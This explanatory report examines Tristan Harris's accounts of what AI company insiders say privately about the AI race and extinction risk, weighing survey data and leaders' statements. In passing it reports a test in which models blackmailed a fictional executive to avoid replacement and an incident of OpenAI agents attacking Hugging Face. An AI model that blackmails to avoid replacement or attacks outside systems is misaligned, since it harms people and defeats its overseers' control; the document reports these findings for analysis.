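# Tristan Harris on what AI company leaders and staff say in private about risk

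## Who Tristan Harris is and the calls he says he received in January 2023

Tristan Harris is a technology ethicist and campaigner who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit focused on how technology affects society. Most people know him from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Since 2023 he has spoken mostly about artificial intelligence, and he often tells audiences what people inside AI companies say in private. These companies, also called labs, train the most capable general models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Harris says these insiders describe a race that none of them can stop, and that some of their leaders would accept a real chance of human extinction.

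His access comes from his career. He told the podcaster Chris Williamson, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that he studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and that college friends of his started Instagram. While working at Google in 2012 and 2013, he sent about 50 colleagues a slide deck about the power a few designers held over everyone's attention. It spread through the company, and he became a design ethicist there, working out how to design products without exploiting psychological weaknesses. He said that he and his team have known people at all the technology companies for a decade. A worried engineer might plausibly call someone with those connections before calling a newspaper.

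Harris campaigns for policy change and is open about passing on what people tell him for that purpose. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018 to educate technology leaders and policymakers about the harms of social media, according to How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024). The notes to *Spotlight on AI*, an episode of the Center's podcast, link to his remarks on a meeting with President Biden about regulating AI. His campaigning doesn't discredit him, and it may well be why insiders went to him. But a reporter would normally look for a second source and ask the company for its side.

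Three questions help in weighing anything he passes on:

- Who spoke? Harris may name the person, describe them, or leave them anonymous.
- How many steps away was he? If someone told Harris a thing directly, his report is a first-hand account. If that person was relaying what somebody else had said, it is second-hand. Sometimes he offers his own reading of what leaders think or want without attributing the words to anyone, and that is an inference.
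- Could anyone check it, using a recording, a document, another witness or some later event?

### The calls from inside the labs

The earliest telling is in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk that Harris gave with Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris said he had felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had called from inside the Manhattan Project to tell him that the world was about to change and the deployment was dangerous, and to ask whether he would "help from the outside". He immediately explained that Oppenheimer was "more of a metaphor of a large number of people" in the industry, some of whom may have been in the room. Near the end, he mentioned "dozens and dozens and dozens of phone calls" with the top AI safety people he and Raskin knew. He did not say when he was first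 approached or mention being asked to go to Washington. On the talk's 2023 episode page, the Center's staff wrote that it conveyed the concerns of people "inside AI labs".

By the spring of 2026, when Harris was promoting the documentary *The AI Doc*, his account included a date and a sequence of events. In late March he told Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, that he and Raskin had both received calls in January 2023 from people inside the labs. He said the callers spoke about GPT-4 before its release, warned of a huge jump in capability and said the race between the companies was out of control. They told him to wake up the institutions in Washington and the public. He said that he and Raskin then interviewed a hundred people and turned what they heard into the talk. A week later he told Williamson that the callers had asked him to use his connections in DC. On 10 April, in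 an interview with the writer Sam Harris (no relation) that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Tristan Harris described the callers as friends from the technology industry who now worked at AI labs, and the interviewees as "the top 100 people in AI". He gave a shorter version on the podcast Talk Easy, which also included the calls from inside the labs and the comparison to Oppenheimer.

The core of Harris's account hardly changes in three years. He says that worried people in the industry came to him, that they thought the companies were releasing AI unsafely, and that they wanted an outsider's help. The later versions are more detailed. In 2026 he describes actual phone calls, made in January 2023 for a specific purpose, while a listener in 2023 could not have told whether the Oppenheimer image was based on any single call.

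Some of the growth has an innocent explanation. Harris did tell the 2023 audience that he and Raskin believed "major step functions in AI" were coming, but he presented this as their own belief rather than a tip. If staff at a lab had told him about an unreleased model, he had good reason not to mention it on stage before the launch. The change in the interviewees is harder to explain this way. AI safety researchers study the dangers of AI for a living, so their worry is unsurprising, but alarm among the top hundred people in the whole field would be a much bigger finding. Harris may be describing the same conversations both times. If so, the earlier, more modest description is probably the safer one to rely on.

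On the first of the three questions, Harris describes the callers but names none of them in any of these tellings. He does well on the second, since he reports what people said to him, but the wording is his own. In the Sam Harris interview, he gives the warning as a short speech addressed to "Tristan" but attributes it to several friends at once, so it must be a composite. He told Hagens about several callers, then described a reply he made to one person.

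Nobody outside the conversations can confirm who called or what they said. GPT-4 did arrive in March 2023, and Harris now cites its bar exam score as the kind of leap his callers meant. But every account that mentions this warning dates from long after the release, so the warning can't be counted as a prediction that came true. Harris's actions are better evidence for the calls. He told Sam Harris that he left an effective altruism conference in about 2015 frustrated that people there were preoccupied with AI, a risk he did not then take seriously. When the calls came, his first reaction was to ask why the many people already working on AI safety didn't have it handled. Within weeks he and Raskin were touring New York, Washington and San Francisco with a talk about AI, and the Center turned most of its effort to the subject. Calls from people he trusted would explain why he changed his mind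 early in 2023.

### What the 2023 talk asked for

Harris and Raskin talked about companies pushing chatbots out to the public as fast as possible, and about what might follow, such as scams with cloned voices, automated hacking and the collapse of any shared sense of what is real. In one example, Raskin had posed as a 13-year-old, and Snapchat's chatbot missed plain signs of grooming. They told their audience they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can. In the scenario Raskin sketched, an AI becomes smarter than people, starts to improve itself, and then carries out some instruction in a way that kills everyone. He called this a real concern.

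Harris said everybody he and Raskin had asked told them that it would help most to slow the public release of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. "This is not about stopping the research," he added, saying that companies could go on researching as fast as they liked. Raskin also passed on proposals that developers should know who is getting access to a new model and should be liable if it leaks and does harm. The talk is therefore poor evidence that insiders in early 2023 wanted AI development to halt.

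Although the speakers had set aside the loss-of-control scenario, Harris twice told the audience that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from a failure to control AI at 10% or more. He asked listeners whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The extinction figure is the only claim in the talk that anyone can look up, and the Center listed it first among the episode's takeaways.

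### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked a random subset of them the question Harris cited, and 162 answered. They gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so half did say 10% or more, but Harris left out the second half of the question, which covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power over events.

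AI Impacts asked another subset about the broader risk of future AI advances causing the same outcomes by any route, and the median answer was 5%. That is odd, because the broader risk includes the narrower one and can't be smaller. The researchers suggested that the gap might be noise between two small groups, or might come from a known quirk of judgement in which a more specific story feels more likely.

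In May 2023, Mathias Sundin, who writes for the site Warp News, criticized Harris by name in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 invitations and got a response rate of 4%. He complained that Harris and others had picked the question with the higher number. He also pointed out that respondents to a question about AI's overall effect gave an extremely good outcome an average probability of 24% and an extremely bad one 14%. He objected to the plane analogy too, arguing that nobody yet knew how to build the AI in question, so the survey was more like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet.

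Sundin's 4% is wrong because it counts people who never saw the question as though they had refused to answer it. Katja Grace (2025), who leads the surveys, explained in *FAQ*, a reply to critics, that her team randomly assigns most questions to only a fraction of respondents to keep each questionnaire short. In the 2023 survey, 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it. The relevant response rate for 2022 is the 17%. Still, 162 respondents is a small group, and sampling error alone could move "half" by about eight percentage points in either direction.

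A bigger survey soon tested the number. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported on 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, who answered in the autumn of 2023. The response rate was 15%. The results for the two years look like this:

| Probability of | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from inability to control AI (Harris's figure) | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
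| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559 answers, median 5%, mean 14% | 2,704 answers, median 5%, mean 9% |

Harris's figure held up with four times as many people, and so did the gap between the two questions, so the gap is more likely due to the wording than to noise. It may also look larger than it is, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more. Harris was quoting the top of that range, and "between a third and a half" would have been a fairer, if less memorable, line for the talk.

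Most of the people invited to the survey never replied, and those who were worried may have been more willing to take part. In January 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of an alarmist bias. Grace has a fairly strong answer, which is that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This supports the 5% figure more than the claim that half say 10%. Grace also conceded that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction, and warned that summarizing the results as "risk of extinction," as Harris's sentence does, can mislead.

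The survey can't measure the risk from AI in the way the plane comparison implies. An aircraft engineer can draw on test flights and crash records. Grace and colleagues wrote that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and cited a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, found that many of them had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. The survey does show that serious worry was common among researchers in 2022 and 2023, well beyond the people likely to telephone Harris.

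Newer figures of the same kind are scarce. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for expert opinion. Attendees at that event, held at Harvard, had a median estimate between 40% and 60% before it began, which suggests that it drew people who were already worried about AI risk. Some insiders have begun to give their odds under their own names. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

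## The claim that AI companies are in a race none of them can stop

Harris says that each AI company speeds up because it expects its rivals to, and that none could end the race alone even if its leaders wanted to. He has said this since 2023, but his account of what the companies are racing towards has changed.

### What Harris heard and what he worked out himself

In *The AI Dilemma*, Raskin presented the race as a general rule about technology. He told the audience that any technology that confers power starts a race, that the race ends in tragedy unless the players coordinate, and that no single player can stop it. He added that *The Social Dilemma* had really been about this. The introduction to The Singju Post's transcript describes AI companies as "caught in a race", also without attributing this to insiders. The accounts that have Harris's January 2023 callers complaining about the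 race are from 2026. The callers may well have complained about it, but Harris and Raskin already had the theory from years of criticizing social media, and people tend to interpret what they hear as confirming a theory they already hold.

Lester Holt of NBC interviewed Harris and Raskin in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences* (March 2023). Harris said that the launch of ChatGPT was "like firing the starting gun", and that the other companies then decided they would lose to Microsoft unless they released something too. He didn't say anyone had told him this, so it is best read as his inference. When Holt asked whether a chief executive could realistically pause, Harris said it was "not realistic to ask one company". He wanted the companies to come together, as nations had when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

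NBC asked some of the companies to respond. Microsoft said that AI could help solve some of humanity's biggest problems and that it was important to make the tools available "with guardrails". Google said it was committed to responsible development, including "rigorous testing and ethics reviews". Neither reply, as NBC reported it, addressed the race.

In November 2025, Harris told Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that people at the very top of the AI industry fear someone with "less good values" will get to AGI first and leave them "forever a slave to their future" (The Singju Post, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, 2025). When Bartlett remarked that Harris had those conversations, Harris said yes, then mentioned Geoffrey Hinton and Roman Yampolskiy, two researchers who warn about AI and don't run AI companies. (The transcript is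 garbled here, and he may have meant that both had been on the show.) Harris therefore seems to be giving a first-hand account, but he doesn't say who told him this or when. In 2026, Raskin described the same attitude as "the common frame inside Silicon Valley" (Masters of Scale, *The race no one can win*). He works with Harris and moves in the same circles, so his account adds little independent support.

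Harris also told Bartlett that the companies are really racing to automate AI research. At present, human researchers read papers, think of improvements, write the code and run experiments. If an AI could do all that, a company could run 100 million copies of it, and each improvement would speed up the next. Harris says this process, called recursive self-improvement, is why the companies care so much about AI that can program. He gave this as his account of what the companies believe and didn't attribute it to a conversation. Raskin, however, said that people he and Harris know at the labs report that humans there hardly write code any more and mostly direct AI that does.

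This race differs from the one Harris described to NBC. The slower public releases called for in the 2023 talk would ease a race to deploy chatbots but do much less to ease a race to automate research, because companies do that work internally before anything reaches the public.

### Why companies might race when they would all rather go slowly

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has a simple model of this trap. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to go slowly or to race. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

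| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by going slowly and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A then slows down alone, it drops from 1 to 0 while B rises from 1 to 4, so B has no reason to follow.

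A binding agreement changes the result by penalizing companies that race. Suppose the penalty is 2. Racing against a slow rival now brings 4 − 2 = 2, which is worse than the 3 from going slowly. Racing against a racing rival brings 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from going slowly. Both companies now do better by going slowly, provided that violators are caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the expected penalty falls to 1, and racing is exactly as good as going slowly.

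Rivals who deal with each other year after year can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer, since each can punish the other's cheating next time. The prospect of recursive self-improvement makes this harder. If the winner gets a lead that nobody can close, its rivals may never get a chance to punish it for cheating.

The model depends on leaders valuing a solo win at 4. Raskin says that people inside the companies describe a plan that would fit this. They expect to be racing towards a cliff, gaining more powerful weapons as they approach it, and they hope to get there first, turn around, knock out everyone else and stop. A leader who thought that a rushed AI might kill everyone could value a solo win much less. (Harris says that some leaders do not see extinction as the worst outcome.)

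If a solo win is worth 2 instead of 4, A does best by copying B. Let *p* be the chance A assigns to B going slowly. Going slowly then gives A 3*p* on average, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so going slowly is better whenever *p* is above one half. With these payoffs, believable promises might be enough to end the race, while in the original table they would not.

### What a chief executive told Stuart Russell

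Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a similar, independent account. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he recalls speaking to the chief executive of an AI company, whom he would not name. The executive saw an "arms race" from which no company could withdraw, and thought that only government regulation could stop it. The executive also thought such regulation was unlikely without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell's account is first-hand, and it is more specific than Harris's remarks to Bartlett because it concerns one leader in one conversation.

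Russell made a broader claim at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Courthouse News reported that he believed the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally" because investors would fire them. He said that some had told him this privately and others had said it in public. Fortune (2026) reported that he also expected competitors to replace any company that stopped. Even a chief executive willing to accept the 0 in the table might not be able to choose it, since the investors could appoint someone who would race.

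Russell is a better second witness than Raskin, even though he, like Harris, speaks publicly about the dangers of AI and doesn't name his source. Russell and Harris may also have heard from some of the same people.

### China, excuses and inevitability

Bartlett put the most common objection to Harris, that if American companies slow down, China will get to AGI first. Harris replied that people who argue this accept that the AI now under development is uncontrollable but then, without noticing the switch, worry that China will build a controllable version. He cited a test in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive between 79% and 96% of the time to avoid being replaced. He said China's Communist Party cares most about survival and control, so it should not want uncontrollable AI either. He also pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries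 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

This is a good reason to negotiate, but it would persuade only governments that agree with Harris about control. A government that thought it could manage the risk would still want the economic and military advantages that Harris says AI will bring. The ozone case was also easier because, as Harris mentioned, industry could switch to substitute chemicals. Bartlett offered climate change as a less encouraging precedent, since countries had understood that threat for decades and economic incentives had still outweighed it.

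A more cynical objection is that "we can't stop" is a convenient belief for anyone who gets rich by carrying on. Harris partly agrees. He told Bartlett that the leaders all care about humanity "on some level", but that the race lets each of them feel like a good guy by believing that somebody worse would otherwise build the technology. That is his interpretation, and outsiders can't easily tell a sincere belief from a convenient one. One rough test is whether a company supports rules that would bind both it and its rivals. A company that is really trapped should want such rules, but a company in the lead might also want them if they would keep its rivals behind.

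Harris also argues that believing the race is inevitable helps make it so. If the people building and funding AI all think nobody can stop it, he says, their belief "co-creates the inevitability". Raskin compares calling something inevitable to "casting a spell".

In the original table, this can't be right about the companies themselves, because racing is the better choice whatever they believe about each other. It could be right if a solo win is worth only 2, since each company's choice then depends on whether it trusts the other. The belief could also do harm outside the companies, by persuading voters and officials that seeking a binding agreement is pointless. Raskin seems to have this in mind when he asks whether anyone has locked delegates from 100 countries in a hotel for six weeks until they agreed on something. Harris therefore has to be careful with his own message. "No company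 can stop this alone" is an argument for an agreement, but an audience that forgets the word "alone" will hear an argument for giving up.

### What the leaders said in September 2026

The race claim stopped depending on anonymous sources in September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, though not for training to stop. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Anthropic committed on its own to giving such evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but Amodei left limits on speed to coordination, beginning with companies in democratic countries and extending, if possible, to authoritarian governments. Some of the coordination between companies would need government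 support for legal reasons. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, took Amodei's position as an acknowledgment that safety concerns conflict with competition.

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to make a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said, adding that he would not "pre-announce private discussions" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He also said that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on understanding its models and keeping them under control. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on the day of the essay, all four of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

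These statements support much of what Harris had told Bartlett ten months earlier. Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom" and wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Both men wanted to slow down together with their rivals. Altman was less willing to say that he was trapped. Shontell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Altman said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. If he meant it, Russell was wrong about at least one chief executive's fear of investors, though Altman had not yet tested the claim.

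The leaders' statements in 2026 don't show what anyone said privately in 2023. Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense" then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, and that he had changed his mind only in the last few months. By his own account, he would not have preferred a joint slowdown to racing in 2023. His account is compatible with Harris's story about the calls, since staff may have been worried when their bosses were not, but it fits poorly with Russell's belief in February 2026 that every chief executive already wanted to disarm.

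On 15 September, the hosts of *TMZ Live* asked Harris why people should not be cynical about the sudden warnings. TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that new evidence and tests had frightened the chief executives and their scientists. He thought that pressure from the public and Congress could bring together powerful men who hate losing to each other. The leaders' own accounts support his point about new evidence. Amodei cited the speed of progress since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman called the same incident his company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. But if new evidence changed the leaders' minds in 2026, they were not simply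 admitting to something they had believed since 2023.

Others were more suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that the race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Like Harris in 2023, he doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and he wrote that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. The companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, were harsher, calling this "a ruse".

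By early October the industry was signing a safety pact with President Trump, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described it as voluntary in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. A voluntary pact slows a race only if a company is harmed by breaking it, such as through damage to its reputation. Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*.

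## The claim that some leaders accept human extinction or replacement

A chief executive could feel trapped in a race and still dread where it leads. Harris makes a further claim, that some of the people running AI companies would knowingly take a real chance of human extinction. He also says that some think it would be fine for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. (People might survive such a replacement, but they would no longer be in charge.)

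When Harris and Raskin spoke to NBC in March 2023, Raskin cited a survey of AI researchers as his evidence about extinction. Asked for his own view in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, he said "I don't know!" Harris made his two main reports about the leaders' own attitudes to Steven Bartlett in November 2025, within a few minutes of each other.

### What a friend told Harris

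Bartlett asked what really motivates the chief executives. Harris said a friend had interviewed many people at the very top of the AI companies and had just reported back to him and some others. According to The Singju Post's transcript, the friend said that when he grilled them about why they were doing this, many would "retreat into" determinism, the idea that technology follows a fixed course, and would say that digital life would inevitably replace biological life and that this would be a good thing anyway.

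The friend then said that, at bottom, these people want to meet the most intelligent entity they have ever encountered, and that they have an "ego religious intuition" that they will somehow be part of it. In the friend's account, they find it thrilling to start a fire, and since they feel they will die either way, they would rather light it and see what happens.

These words are the friend's second-hand summary of many conversations, and Harris doesn't attribute any of them to a leader. The part about determinism and digital life may fairly summarize what people said, but the ego-religious intuition is probably the friend's interpretation, because hardly anyone would describe their own motives that way. The summary doesn't give the number of interviewees who held all of these beliefs, and someone could think replacement is inevitable and still hate the idea. The grilling also matters, because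 people who have already given more ordinary answers may fall back on strange ones under pressure.

"Die either way" could mean that the leaders will die of old age, or that somebody else's AI will kill them. Harris seems to mean old age, since he added that some of them think AI could reverse ageing and let them live forever. On that reading, a 60-year-old founder has much less to lose from the gamble than a child does.

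Harris didn't name the friend, so the account can't be traced any further. If the friend really had "just" come back, the interviews probably took place in 2025, but Harris may have been repeating an older story. Some later versions leave the friend out. In a transcript of the episode's opening trailer by the transcription service Cockatoo, the line about lighting the fire comes straight after Harris's own description of the race. In the Singju Post's transcript of his April 2026 interview with Williamson, Harris says in his own voice that people at OpenAI hope to build a god that replaces humanity, "from a kind of ego-religious intuition". Anyone who heard both interviews could easily count one friend's phrase as two pieces of evidence.

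### The co-founder who would go for utopia

Harris also described a co-founder of "one of the most powerful of these companies" who was presented with the idea of a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. The co-founder supposedly replied, "Well, I would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia."

It isn't clear whether Harris was present for the conversation. He said he had heard this "from one of the co-founders", which sounds first-hand. But he introduced the story by saying that he and Bartlett both knew people who had had private conversations, and a moment later he called it "what I had heard in this particular situation". In Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God* (2026), a discussion recorded at Davos, he says that he and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio both talk to people at the top of the labs. That makes it plausible that he heard this directly,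 but doesn't confirm it.

Harris also doesn't say that the co-founder believed the risk was 20%. Someone put those odds to him, and he said what he would do. A person could accept a 20% risk in a thought experiment while believing the real figure was 1% or 50%. We learn from his answer how much risk he says he would tolerate, but people are often bolder in hypotheticals than when they have to act.

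Bartlett said the story was "almost verbatim" what he had heard from a very successful friend, who was describing a conversation with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Bartlett was shocked by how blasé the founder had been. Both accounts may come from the same conversation, since Bartlett's friend could have told other people in the same circles and the story could have reached Harris that way. One founder may also have said this to several people. The match would show that the attitude is shared only if two different founders had said it, and neither Bartlett nor Harris gave a name that would settle this.

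The order of events weakens the match further. Bartlett gave his version after hearing Harris's, when it would have been easy to remember the two as more alike than they were. Five months earlier, he had told Geoffrey Hinton about a billionaire friend's account of what one AI company leader privately thinks. According to the Singju Post transcript, he said that the leader doesn't care about the harm and expects a dystopia in which nobody works. He mentioned neither an 80/20 gamble nor extinction. Bartlett could have heard about the gamble later or from someone else, but he probably would have mentioned it to Hinton if he had already known about it.

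### Working through the gamble

Would it be irrational to take the co-founder's bet? Give the present a value of 0, utopia a value of *U* and extinction a value of −*D*. The expected value of going ahead is each outcome's value multiplied by its chance, added together, or 0.8*U* − 0.2*D*. This is above 0 only if *D* < 4*U*. So someone who takes the bet on these terms must think that extinction is less than four times as bad as utopia is good. The limit depends heavily on the odds:

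| Chance of extinction | Going ahead beats the present if |
|---|---|
| 1% | *D* < 99*U* |
| 5% | *D* < 19*U* |
| 10% | *D* < 9*U* |
| 20% | *D* < 4*U* |
| 50% | *D* < *U* |

A person who thought utopia would last for millions of years might honestly put *D* below 4*U*. The argument is weaker in limiting the choice to gambling now or keeping the present forever. The co-founder said he would "accelerate", and the obvious alternative is to go more slowly.

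Suppose a few years of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but the delay would cause a loss *C* from benefits arriving late, including the lives of people who die waiting for cures. Waiting is then worth 0.9*U* − 0.1*D* − *C*, and rushing is better only if *C* is greater than 0.1*U* + 0.1*D*. Even if extinction were only as bad as utopia is good, the loss would have to exceed a fifth of the value of utopia. A leader can therefore favor the 80/20 bet and still have no good reason to hurry, unless waiting would not reduce the risk.

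The belief that AI is inevitable changes the calculation by lowering the value of abstaining. If a leader thinks extinction is ten times as bad as utopia is good, so *D* = 10*U*, going ahead is worth 0.8*U* − 2*U* = −1.2*U*. This leader would refuse the bet if refusing meant that nobody took it. But if the leader is 90% sure that a rival will run the same risk anyway, abstaining is worth 0.9 × −1.2*U* = −1.08*U*, which is only slightly better than going ahead.

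People in a race also commonly believe that their own company is a little safer. If a leader thinks their company would bring the risk down from 20% to 18%, going ahead is worth 0.82*U* − 1.8*U* = −0.98*U*. That is better than abstaining if a rival is certain to go ahead, so the leader takes the gamble despite thinking it is terrible. But if the leader is only 80% sure that a rival will go ahead, abstaining is worth −0.96*U*, which is slightly better. And if joining the race makes everyone else hurry, the two percentage points of extra safety could easily disappear.

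This is why Harris puts so much effort into arguing against inevitability. In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk he gave seven months before the Bartlett interview, Harris (2025) said he wanted people "to choose differently" with AI than they had with social media. If he could persuade leaders that there was even a modest chance of everyone stopping, some would have a reason to hold back.

Harris's two reports, however, describe different attitudes. The people his friend interviewed sound resigned, as though they had no say in the decision. The co-founder sounds as though he finds the odds favorable, and he could take the bet without any belief in inevitability. The friend's interviewees also said that replacement would be good. Someone who believes that would assign extinction a much smaller *D*, provided that AI survived, and might not see any outcome as a loss.

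### Who agreed to the bet?

Harris's main objection to the co-founder concerns consent rather than arithmetic. He told Bartlett that the public had never agreed to let six people take that gamble for everyone else. Even if an operation with an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death is a good deal, the surgeon still needs the patient's agreement.

The calculation also depends on whose idea of utopia *U* measures. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about Silicon Valley culture, told the podcaster Zershaaneh Qureshi that researchers there look forward to immortality and a life of leisure on a basic income. She said that many Americans want to work and that plenty of people don't want to live forever. If she is right, much of the public would assign this utopia a lower value than the founder's *U*.

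The usual reply is that nobody consented to delay either, least of all people with diseases that AI might cure. On The Great Simplification, Harris conceded that he can't predict what good things faster progress would bring, and said of himself and those who want to accelerate that "we're both rolling a dice". He argues that the two gambles differ, because a cure for cancer wouldn't stop an AI that had escaped human control, while such an AI could make the cure worthless. Unanimous consent is too much to ask, since no government could act if it needed everyone to agree. A more realistic demand is that people who can be voted out should decide how much risk is acceptable. That demand doesn't depend on the co-founder's story being true, because company leaders have publicly acknowledged serious risks and carried on.

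### What Harris infers about leaders' minds

Much of what Harris says on this subject is his own reading. He introduced one passage to Bartlett with "if you think about it from their perspective" and described three outcomes as a leader might see them:

- The AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its maker wants, and it is controllable. The leader becomes "God and emperor of the world".
- The AI is aligned but out of control. It runs everything, which Harris says is "not that bad an outcome" for the leader.
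- The AI is neither, and it kills everyone. The leader was still the person who built the digital god that replaced humanity.

Harris contrasts this with nuclear war, which each side wants to avoid and knows the other does too. That knowledge helped them negotiate. Harris argues that the public can't count on an AI leader to turn back in time if that leader gets some satisfaction from the worst outcome. His example is the chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who might be proud that the AI god spoke Chinese, though Harris doesn't claim that the executive has said this.

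By the following April, Tristan Harris was using stronger language. In The Singju Post's transcript, he told Sam Harris that the leaders have "subconsciously" come to terms in advance with the end of the world and their own deaths. He prefaced this with "I think," and it could hardly be more than a guess, since the leaders couldn't have told anyone about an attitude they didn't know they had. The "I think" is missing from the episode's page, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, where Sam Harris listed "the psychology of tech CEOs indifferent to extinction risk" among the topics, as if their indifference were established.

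Harris told Williamson that by "death wish" he meant that people at the top of the industry are willing to gamble because they think nobody can stop AI, not that they want to die. This is the inevitability argument again, and people can believe it without accepting extinction.

Other things Harris told Williamson count against the darker reading. He said that the people building AI would "most prefer" a world in which everyone basically stopped and took the time to develop it slowly. He also said that AI company leaders are building bunkers, which would be odd if they had accepted their own deaths. Different leaders may hold different views, but in that case his account blurs the differences by calling them all "they".

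### Musk and Thiel

Harris also cites public statements. He told Bartlett that Elon Musk had given "the same number", 20%, in an interview with Joe Rogan, and that Musk had decided he would "prefer to be there when it happens" if everything went wrong. Five months later, he told Sam Harris that Musk would "rather be around to see it than to not", and that he thought Musk had made the remark at the Cannes Film Festival "or something in France".

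Musk may have said similar things in both places, or Harris may have merged two appearances. Harris was quoting from memory, so neither version is a reliable record of Musk's exact words.

The 20% figure, if Harris has it right, is more useful than the anonymous co-founder's answer because it would be a leader's own estimate, and Musk has kept building AI. Musk's remark about being there is weaker evidence. An astronomer who couldn't deflect an asteroid might still want to watch it arrive without wanting the impact. Musk is taking part in the race, and the remark excuses that only if he also thinks he can't stop it. Bartlett recalled a tweet in which Musk said much the same. Harris himself added the wish to "have my god be the thing that took over", speaking as though he were Musk.

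Harris says that Peter Thiel stuttered for 17 seconds when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the human species should endure. Thiel is a technology investor and doesn't run one of the leading AI companies. Williamson objected that the clip had made sense to him in context, because Thiel had been talking about human suffering. They then played the clip. Douthat had just brought up people in AI who hope to create a successor species or merge mind and machine when he asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "I don't know", then "I would, I would", and when Douthat pressed him, "Yes." He added that he would also like to "radically solve these problems", then talked about transhumanism and turning the natural body into an immortal one.

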